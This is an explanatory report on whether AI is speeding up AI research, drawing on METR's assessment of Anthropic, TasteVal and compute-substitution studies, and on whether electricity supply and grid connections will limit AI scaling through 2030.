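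In August 2026 the group reduced its reliance on the time horizon and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32 adds only four months, but raising the doubling time from five months to ten adds 21. The forecast therefore now depends less on a guess about what full automation requires and more on a growth rate, which comes largely from surveys of AI company staff.

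### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI's contribution to AI research has begun to matter is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined unreleased models' scores, records of compute and efficiency, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusions at length.

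The doubling is better supported than the 80%. The 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, a version of Epoch's, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of this evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz, who finds the result unsurprising, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump in otherwise unchanged progress. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. That would make the later pace look more impressive.

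METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this does not establish that AI caused the rest. Better management, luck or a backlog of good ideas could also have contributed, and METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Readers lack some of the evidence that would help them decide, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public and removed most of what METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

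Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure of a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. Even if individuals did become 12 times as productive, the company would not move 12 times as fast, because much of AI progress depends on things other than staff time.

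A METR staff note from July 2026 calculates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would be, given that they were producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken half of their time before AI, and code and other work combine in the way economists usually assume, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The laboratory's progress speeds up by less than that, because its researchers still have to share the same chips. For a laboratory's overall pace to double, its researchers' productivity would therefore have to rise by a good deal more than a factor of two.

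Lifland and colleagues translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, equivalent to crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They have not settled on an explanation for the miss. A model with this many guessed inputs can be adjusted to fit the new figure in several ways, which could produce different forecasts.

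An intelligence explosion would also require the pace of progress to keep rising after it had doubled. If Anthropic now stayed at twice its old rate, it would simply make two years of progress each year. METR found that AI was mostly assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important. According to CNA, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

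Conversely, a laboratory could be relying heavily on AI even if its pace of progress had not changed. If ideas are getting harder to find, the laboratory needs more research ability every year just to keep its pace. AI could supply that extra ability, and so be a major cause of progress, while the laboratory's scores stayed on trend. Progress speeds up only if research ability grows faster than the problems get harder.

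### Can AI choose the right experiments?

AI has automated coding further than any other part of research, but the second stage of the AI Futures Model depends on research judgement. Until recently, forecasters had to guess how fast that was improving. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this judgement with eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing the data for training a small language model. The AI under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate coding agent does the programming in every run. Each attempt may use one data-centre chip for 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

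The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. This matters for AI that does AI research because choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as running them twice as fast.

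The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's improvement over a simple starting solution, has steadily doubled every 14.6 months. Further gains late in a run take a great deal of compute, so a slightly better solution can save many chip-hours. The three-month trend therefore measures how quickly models match a good human result, and is much weaker evidence of how far they can surpass it.

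The tasks also suit AI unusually well because a scoring program gives fast, reliable feedback. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The strongest human experts were better at telling real improvements from noise. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

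Another AI system classified 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Most tuned or combined known methods, some altered a component, and none introduced a component that was new to the literature. None of the human solutions did either: 20% tuned known methods, 72% combined them and 8% altered a component. Forty hours on one chip apparently leaves little room for invention, so the result is little evidence of whether AI would invent more or less than people in a setting that allowed it.

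TasteVal gives every participant a fixed problem, so it does not test how well they choose which problem to work on, and AI looks weaker at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. The model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and human researchers are estimated to reach 77%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of computing later published. The AI agents often found the right general direction but were much worse than the human researchers at turning it into a concrete approach.

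Both of these tests measure judgement by agreement with human researchers, so an AI with better ideas than the field would score badly until the field caught up. TasteVal avoids this by checking choices against outcomes, but it leaves out choices whose outcomes take years to appear. In the evidence so far, AI has matched experts at running short, well-defined investigations but is behind them at deciding what to investigate.

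When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's growth rate with their own in the AI Futures Model and kept his other assumptions, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn call it a naive extrapolation and do not offer it as a forecast.

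They also added their result to the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out research judgement. In a fully automated laboratory, the loop then becomes self-sustaining across most of the plausible range of one key parameter, the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. On this account, the last stretch of automation would matter far more than earlier stretches.

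### Chips, sequence and retraining

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by a co-author of a report that treats such an explosion as a serious possibility, calls a shortage of compute the best objection to it. The strength of the objection depends on how easily research labor can replace compute, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution between the two.

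Suppose research output depends equally on AI labour and on compute for experiments, and labour increases a thousandfold while compute stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, meaning that labour can readily replace compute, output rises about 266-fold. If it is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could make it more than double. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips is plausible in the first case and nearly impossible in the second.

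Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model finds that compute and labour are substitutes. A second model assumes that useful experiments must be large enough to resemble frontier models, which have been growing, and finds that compute and labour are complements. The result therefore depends on what counts as an experiment. The data come from a period when nearly all the researchers were human and no company had ever had vastly more researchers than its compute could support.

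History gives some support to the less favourable answer. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a researcher at the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not just be scaled up from small versions. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* roughly estimates that the returns to better software are about a third as large once the compute used in research is counted, which would be enough to make the loop fade.

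A laboratory can partly make up for a shortage of chips, though. The AI Futures Project expects a laboratory with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. Better judgement also gets more out of each experiment, as TasteVal's multiplier shows. Thinking longer may help a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38%, though the margin of error included no gain. The extra reasoning also runs on chips, and it raised the total cost by 53%. Research would still depend on compute, but these options make it hard to believe the extreme case, in which additional intelligence is useless without more hardware.

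Even unlimited chips would not let a laboratory do everything at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from July 2026, argues that research is limited either by its raw inputs or by the ability to divide, coordinate and combine the work, whichever is scarcer. Some steps must also happen in order. A researcher can't use the result of one experiment to design the next until the first has finished, and a training run is itself a long sequence of adjustments. If a tenth of a project's time goes on steps that must run in order, no number of parallel workers can make the project more than ten times faster.

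Epoch AI expects the difficulty of using more researchers effectively to matter more in future than it has in the past. The supply of researchers used to grow slowly enough for organisations to find ways of using them, but automation could multiply it within months. Teams of AI agents that split up a task are an early method of coordination, and AI may improve such methods. AI can also think faster during steps that must be done in sequence, but it still has to wait for the computer time that each step takes.

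The last delay is between finding an improvement and having an AI that benefits from it. A better training method doesn't improve the AIs doing the research until the laboratory has used it to train new ones. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumed that developers could apply better algorithms to training almost immediately. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training of each leading model explicitly, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

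In the earlier example of the accelerating laboratory, efficiency doubled in 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7. If retraining means that no doubling can take less than three months, the eighth doubling reaches that limit. From then on, efficiency grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate stops rising. The limit may be lower in practice. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one a month, although these may have been different kinds of training and each model did not necessarily build on the one before.

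### How the loop changes the importance of energy

An AI laboratory needs electricity to train models, run experiments and run its AI researchers. The estimates in the previous section had physical compute growing 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together make effective compute grow 11.25-fold. If a power shortage froze physical compute but left research unaffected, effective compute would grow threefold a year. If AI had by then doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, it would grow 3² = 9-fold, close to the 11.25-fold estimate. If a lack of experiments halved the pace instead, it would grow only √3 = 1.7-fold. The same shortage could therefore slow progress slightly or severely, depending on whether AI labour can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

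The effect of a power shortage also depends on when it occurs. Before AI can do most of the research, a shortage delays the models that would take over that work. After that point, a laboratory with enough chips already installed might keep advancing through software improvements alone, in which case blocking new power plants would come too late to have much effect.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration with no growth in compute or human labour. A laboratory past the threshold for this could therefore keep speeding up on its existing power supply, at least until something else ran short. Their rough estimate puts today's laboratories below the threshold, still dependent on new chips and the electricity to run them. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in its training compute, but this does not show that it has passed the threshold, because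 METR did not find that the compute had stopped growing.

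## Whether electricity supply can keep pace with AI computing

The largest AI data centres now need about a gigawatt (GW) each, roughly the output of a typical power station or the demand of a million American homes. If training compute keeps growing at its present rate, a single training run in 2030 will need many times that. Power shortages are therefore among the most common reasons people give for expecting AI progress to slow before it reaches superintelligence.

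### The power a training run needs

The power a run draws depends on how many operations it involves, how soon the developer wants them finished and how efficiently the chips perform them:

average power = training FLOP ÷ (duration × utilisation × FLOP per joule) × overhead.

A joule is the energy that one watt of power delivers in one second. Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Overhead is the power used by the whole facility divided by the power used by its computing equipment, and it mostly reflects cooling.

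Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 2,000 times the size of recent frontier runs, which Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts at around 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, on equipment that can perform 4 × 10^12 operations per joule. It then needs

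2 × 10^29 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 4 × 10^12) ≈ 14.5 billion watts,

or 14.5 GW before overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes an overhead of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, which brings the total to between 17 and 20 GW.

No data centre today is as efficient as the example assumes. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. The site's computing equipment draws up to 946 megawatts (MW), so it performs about 1.2 × 10^12 operations per joule, less than a third of the assumed 4 × 10^12. At that efficiency, the run would need about 50 GW. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate,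 a site would reach the assumed efficiency in mid-2030, just in time for a run in the second half of that year. Developers can also do more of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, which *Slowdown After 2028* estimates roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform.

The assumed duration matters just as much. Over nine months instead of 100 days, the same run would need only 5.4 GW. Epoch AI doubts that runs will get much longer than today's typical few months, because a developer who starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake one who is still training. The power used by frontier runs has grown 2.1-fold a year, but their energy use has grown about threefold a year because runs have also lengthened. If runs stop lengthening, power will have to grow about threefold a year to keep compute on its trend.

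Published estimates for 2030 are lower than 14.5 GW. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), forecast that training a leading model could take more than 4 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year, and Epoch AI extrapolates this trend to 9 GW for the largest system in 2030. *AI in 2030* estimates about 10 GW for the largest training run. These estimates are based on past growth in power, while the 14.5 GW example starts from a target amount of compute. All of them fall within the range that different assumptions about duration and chips would give.

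In November 2026 the largest site in operation was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 was second, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was third at 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. The run in the example needs 14 times the power of New Carlisle. Colossus 2 could complete about a fiftieth of it by working on nothing else for 100 days at 40% utilisation.

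The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, one site would reach 14.5 GW in about January 2030. Construction is not keeping up so far. The largest project under way, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, compared with about 3.6 GW on the trend. The five largest planned sites total 9.1 GW and serve several competing companies. Developers could still catch up if they start soon, since the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

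### Measured demand and projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures on data centres, covering those that run websites, video and business software as well as AI. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reports that demand from AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. However, most of the world's extra demand in 2025 came from industry, household appliances and commercial buildings, according to Bloomberg's *Global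 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate, so its central projection already includes a sharp slowdown. The IEA says supply-chain bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term, though possible later. The projection therefore doesn't show how much electricity AI developers would use if they could get it.

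Epoch AI's extrapolations are much higher. Ostrovsky writes that, on current trends, US AI data centres alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade, while all of US industry averaged 120 GW in 2025. Constant demand of 100 GW would use 876 TWh a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. Data centres do not run at full capacity all the time, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, more cautiously estimated that AI would use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030 if its use grew 1.6-fold a year, or 2.4% if it doubled every year.

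Even AI's present power demand is uncertain. In August 2025 the report by EPRI and Epoch AI put AI power capacity in the United States at around 5 GW, according to Modern Power Systems. Epoch AI estimated about 30 GW worldwide for the end of that year by multiplying the chips that manufacturers had sold by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. If only half of those chips were in the United States, they would need 15 GW, three times the earlier figure and more than a few months of growth could explain. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, quoted by FlowingData (2025), complained that technology companies, data-centre operators, utilities and hardware makers disclose too little for reasonable projections, so forecasts for the United States vary. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts data centres of all kinds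 at 4.4% of national electricity use in 2024, and cites forecasts from 5.7% to 12% for later in the decade. Ostrovsky puts AI's own share at a few percent.

Only a small part of AI's electricity goes into training the models that companies release. OpenAI reportedly spends similar amounts on training models and on running them for users, and its final training runs account for less than a quarter of its research compute. Experiments and abandoned models use most of the rest. Meta devotes about 20% of its AI compute to large training clusters. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it lasted. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of AI compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

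A power shortage would therefore not necessarily stop the largest training runs first. A 14.5 GW run would use about a seventh of a 100 GW national total. A company determined to train a better model could divert power from serving its own customers, or outbid smaller developers for theirs. It would lose revenue by doing so, and could not keep doing it for many years.

### What holds up new supply

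Data centres normally get their power from the grid, and the delays start with the studies required before connecting. The grid operator has to work out how a new power plant or large customer would change the flow of electricity elsewhere and whether lines or substations need upgrading. Works in Progress argues that the United States is constrained by the backlog of projects waiting to connect rather than by a shortage of energy. More than 2,600 GW of proposed projects were waiting in mid-2026, over twice the grid's total installed capacity, according to a Fortune (2026) article in which an investor argues for taking data centres off the grid altogether. That figure overstates how much will be built, since developers often apply in several places and later withdraw.

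Once the studies are complete, a site needs equipment to connect to the grid. Every large site needs transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and the machines that use the power. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, identifies transformers as the main cause of delay. New long-distance lines can take longer, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes waits of up to a decade for new infrastructure. Epoch AI has estimated lead times for very large power plants, and the technology writer Azeem Azhar compares lead times for nuclear reactors. Epoch AI (2025) gives the lead time for data centres themselves.

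| What the developer needs | Typical wait in the US | For comparison | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre of about 1 GW | 2 years or less | xAI's first Colossus site: 122 days | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection for a power plant | 55 months (median) | Under 20 months in 2005 | Works in Progress |
| Transformers | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 years before the AI boom | NYU DRI |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years with AI money behind it | 2–6 years historically | Epoch AI |
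| Nuclear reactor | Over 10 years for some recent ones | Often 7 years or less in China | Azhar |
| Major grid upgrades | Up to 10 years | None given | CFR |

The main problem, shown in the first two rows, is that developers can build a data centre in less than half the time it takes to connect a power plant to the grid. If the median wait stays at 55 months, a typical plant whose developer applies in December 2026 will connect in July 2031. Nearly all the grid-connected supply for 2030 will therefore have to come from plants that already exist or are in the queue.

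These delays have begun to affect construction. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data-centre capacity planned in the United States for 2026 faced delays or cancellations, and that the utility AEP Ohio paused all new data-centre connections because its grid could not absorb them. Some places have also banned new data centres for political reasons.

The sites that matter most to frontier AI have kept closer to schedule. In September 2025 Epoch AI reported plans to expand Abilene to 1.2 GW by 2026. Its 824 MW of computing equipment in November, multiplied by 1.4 to include overhead, comes to 1.15 GW, so it is roughly on time. Meta's Hyperion site was then due in late 2029 or 2030 and is now projected for 2028. Companies announce more projects than they expect to finish, so cancellations among the 12 GW are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem. So far, the richest developers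 seem to get power roughly when they planned to, while smaller or later projects wait.

### Ways round the grid

The quickest way to avoid the queue for a grid connection is to generate electricity on site, usually from natural gas. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by installing its own turbines. In Ohio, the pipeline company Williams planned to spend about $1.6 billion on gas power and pipelines for one site near Columbus under a ten-year deal, according to MishTalk's *AI Data Centers Build Their Own Power Plants*. But burning gas can harm people who live nearby. University of Tennessee researchers found that after xAI installed its turbines, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in the surrounding Memphis neighbourhoods.

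Gas turbines are also scarce now that so many developers want them. A commenter at Apricitas, an economics newsletter, argues that the backlog will make gas less useful as a fast solution for everyone, though developers in a hurry will still use second-hand turbines, temporary plants and smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines. These options suit a project of a few hundred megawatts, but it would be hard to find enough of them for 100 GW.

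Solar panels have no comparable backlog, but they produce nothing at night. If they average a fifth of their rated output, which is realistic in a sunny place, supplying a constant 1 GW takes 5 GW of panels and enough batteries to last until morning. Current battery systems run down after a few hours, as Ostrovsky points out, so a developer would need many of them, or gas generators for long cloudy spells. This is expensive, but perhaps affordable for a developer that has already bought the chips.

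Data centres could also make better use of existing plants and lines. A grid must be large enough for the few hours each year when demand peaks, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky, if data centres partly shut down during those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the US grid could supply another 76 GW. For a single site, that cut is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. CFR cites a Duke University study that found room for roughly 100 GW in the near term without new plants or upgraded lines.

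Losing 22 hours a year seems a very small loss compared with getting access to power several years sooner. A developer can save the state of a training run and resume it later, and can move some users' requests to other regions. Part of the obstacle is trust, because a grid operator needs to be certain that the site will cut its demand at the critical moment. Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. A national total also does not show local limits, since spare capacity in one state does not help a site in another, and each site still needs its own transformers.

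Splitting a training run across several sites avoids some of those local limits. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, so no single plant could supply the run in the worked example. Google has trained a version of Gemini in more than one data centre. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Reinforcement learning should make the split easier, because separate sites can run the model's practice attempts with little communication between them. A split run still needs the same total power, or slightly more.

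More efficient chips reduce the electricity needed for a given computation, and an improvement of 40% a year halves it about every two years. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40% a year. However, developers have so far used every gain to do more computing. Cheaper computation also attracts more use, as Knowledge Problem explains, so efficiency lets a given grid support more computing without reducing the demand on it.

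Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where they could get almost constant sunlight on the right path and would not need a grid connection. But they would have to be very large. Generating 1 GW would take about three square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. A vacuum carries no heat away, so the chips would also need radiators. At room temperature, these would cover about another square kilometre, even if they gave off heat from both sides. Rockets would have to lift all of this, and repairing a failed chip would be far harder than on the ground. No one has come close to operating a gigawatt data centre in orbit, and orbital sites seem unlikely to supply a significant share of AI's power by 2030.

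### The United States and China

China can build power plants much faster than the United States. In 2023 China added 355 GW of generating capacity and the United States added 29 GW, according to figures Azhar quotes from Ember, an energy think tank. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that in 2025 China added 434 GW of wind and solar, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage. This eight-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover different categories and a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas or nuclear. Azhar also counts more than three dozen new reactors in China in a decade and three in the United States. China also makes more transformers and other grid equipment than any other country, so American developers partly depend on a rival for equipment they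 lack.

China cannot use this advantage fully because US export controls cut it off from the best chips. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes China's strategy as a bet on combining cheap power, domestic chips and efficient open models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s on 170 MW. That is less than half the computing per watt of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to be even worse in 2028, after the site has grown.

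To match Colossus 2 with equipment like this, China would need about 14 Horingers and 2.3 GW. It could easily supply the electricity. In 2025 it added that much generation every ten days, even if its new wind and solar plants average only a fifth of their rated output. Chips would be harder to supply, because Huawei cannot get enough of the fast memory they require. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, which is one reason Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them.

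The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in early 2025, and China had 15%, so an American power shortage would not immediately give China the lead. But China's grid could become decisive if the country learned to make good chips in quantity while American sites were still waiting for electrical transformers.

### Will power be the binding limit?

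Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most ambitious projections in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the most advanced models to run on a 10 GW cluster by 2028, costing several hundred billion dollars, and a 100 GW cluster by 2030, costing $1 trillion. He argued that natural gas from about 1,200 new wells could power even the larger cluster.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied in Nautilus that Aschenbrenner had underestimated two limits, energy and data. She accepted that AI would soon outsmart people and then improve its own algorithms. But she argued that 10 GW would require about ten new power plants by 2028, and that a 100 GW cluster would require changes throughout the world economy. To produce far more of one advanced product, a country must produce more of every component, and each component needs materials, approvals and workers. In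 her view, anyone who thought such a cluster and the robot workforce Aschenbrenner also predicted could be built within six years had lost touch with the real world. She expected the robot revolution to take decades.

So far, she has been closer to right than Aschenbrenner about the size of a single cluster. The largest site under construction for 2028 will have less than a quarter of the 10 GW he projected, and the 100 GW he projected for 2030 is ten times what Epoch AI expects the largest training run to need. Electrical transformers illustrate the component problem she described. But she seems too pessimistic about AI's total power, because 100 GW is plausible for the industry as a whole. Chips sold by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW. If that figure grows between 1.6-fold and twofold a year, it will pass 100 GW in 2027 or 2028, spread over hundreds of sites.

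Many organisations now share her view that power is the main obstacle. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". Anthropic estimated in a 2025 report that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and treated this as a serious challenge. Some of the people who say this stand to gain from it. Anthropic was arguing for faster permits and connections, and the investor in Fortune for alternatives to the grid. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to look for evidence beyond their statements.

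In 2024 Epoch AI judged that power was likely to limit training first, followed by chip manufacturing. Its 2025 supercomputer study led to similar headlines, such as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. But by December 2025 its researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Their main reason, which Ostrovsky repeats, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power.

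The first Colossus site illustrates how little electricity costs compared with AI hardware. In March 2025 it had $7 billion of hardware and required 300 MW. If the hardware lasts four years, it costs $1.75 billion a year. Running at full power all year, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site would use about $184 million of electricity, a tenth of the combined cost. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the combined cost by less than 10%, about as much money as leaving the chips idle for five and a half weeks would waste. A developer should be willing to pay twice the normal price, and probably several times, to avoid waiting a year for a grid connection. This is why on-site gas makes sense for AI companies even though it would be too expensive for an aluminium smelter.

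The argument shows that price will not deter AI developers, but not that their money can produce more power in time. By paying more, they can bring old plants back into use, buy electricity from factories and move to the front of the queue for transformers, but they can't train a skilled workforce or build a new transformer factory within a few months. While AI uses a few percent of a country's power, developers can get what they need mainly by outbidding others. At 100 GW, they would be competing with voters and employers for almost as much power as all of US industry uses.

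The outlook is better for the largest training runs. Epoch AI studied a hypothetical national AI project that would enlarge either of two planned sites to 7.4 GW, using around 2% of current generating capacity in one state or 6% in the other. It concluded that chip supply would limit the project more than power would for some time. However, the plan relied on the government's power to requisition electricity from nearby plants, which no private company has. The Institute for Progress was unsure whether the United States could build sites fast enough to stay at the frontier, which it estimated would require 5 GW clusters within five years. Both may be right, since a government acting urgently could do things that the ordinary process does not allow.

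### How to tell which limit binds

Power is the binding limit if an extra gigawatt would lead to more computing but an extra shipment of chips would not. The clearest sign would be a stock of new chips with no power available to run them. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to *AI scaling*. Because efficiency is improving by 40% a year, these chips need about 1.8 times as much power as those sold a year earlier. If the power capacity added each quarter grew more slowly than that for several quarters while chip sales held up, unused chips would accumulate. The 30 GW estimate cannot be used to detect this, because Epoch AI derived it from chip sales, assuming that every chip would run. Epoch AI's satellite survey of sites is a better source, but it covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

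When electricity is the scarce input, operators can get more computing by replacing working chips with newer ones that do two or three times as much with the same power. But in May 2026 Anthropic was still using Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and Epoch AI's data show no reduction in the site's computing power since late 2025. This suggests that companies still want every chip they can get, though Colossus 1 is only one site and part of its equipment is newer than 2024.

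Prices give mixed evidence about whether supply is keeping pace. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame faulty forecasts by the regional grid operator, pointing out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres. A 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with growing demand tended to have lower retail prices, because more customers shared the cost of the same grid. The price of sites that already have a power connection would be more informative than any of these, because developers are short of such sites.

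There is no clear sign yet that companies are cancelling sites for which they have secured both chips and power, as they would if money were the limit, but their spending is becoming hard to sustain. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and plan to spend 75% more in 2026. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) notes that this is more than the world invests in oil and gas production. Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined investment of five such companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After studying Anthropic's finances in August, it still thought money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It adds that the leading laboratories have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. When they can no longer do that, their growth will depend on total production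 of compute, which would have to speed up even though investment is already close to $1 trillion a year.

The evidence for late 2026 is consistent with a shortage of grid connections and equipment that delays many American sites and raises costs, but chips are still scarce enough that companies can power all they have. Power seems more likely to become the tighter limit towards 2030, when the industry may want 100 GW in the United States and power plants now joining the queue will still be waiting to connect. An early test will come in 2028, when the five largest planned sites should all be complete. If they have their buildings and chips but are running well below 9 GW for lack of electricity, there will be much stronger evidence that power is the binding limit.

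## How long a slowdown in computing power would delay superintelligence

A shortage of power, chips or money would probably slow the growth of AI computing power without stopping it. How long this would delay superintelligence depends mostly on whether algorithms keep improving while computing power grows slowly, and on how much AI research is already being done by AI when the slowdown begins.

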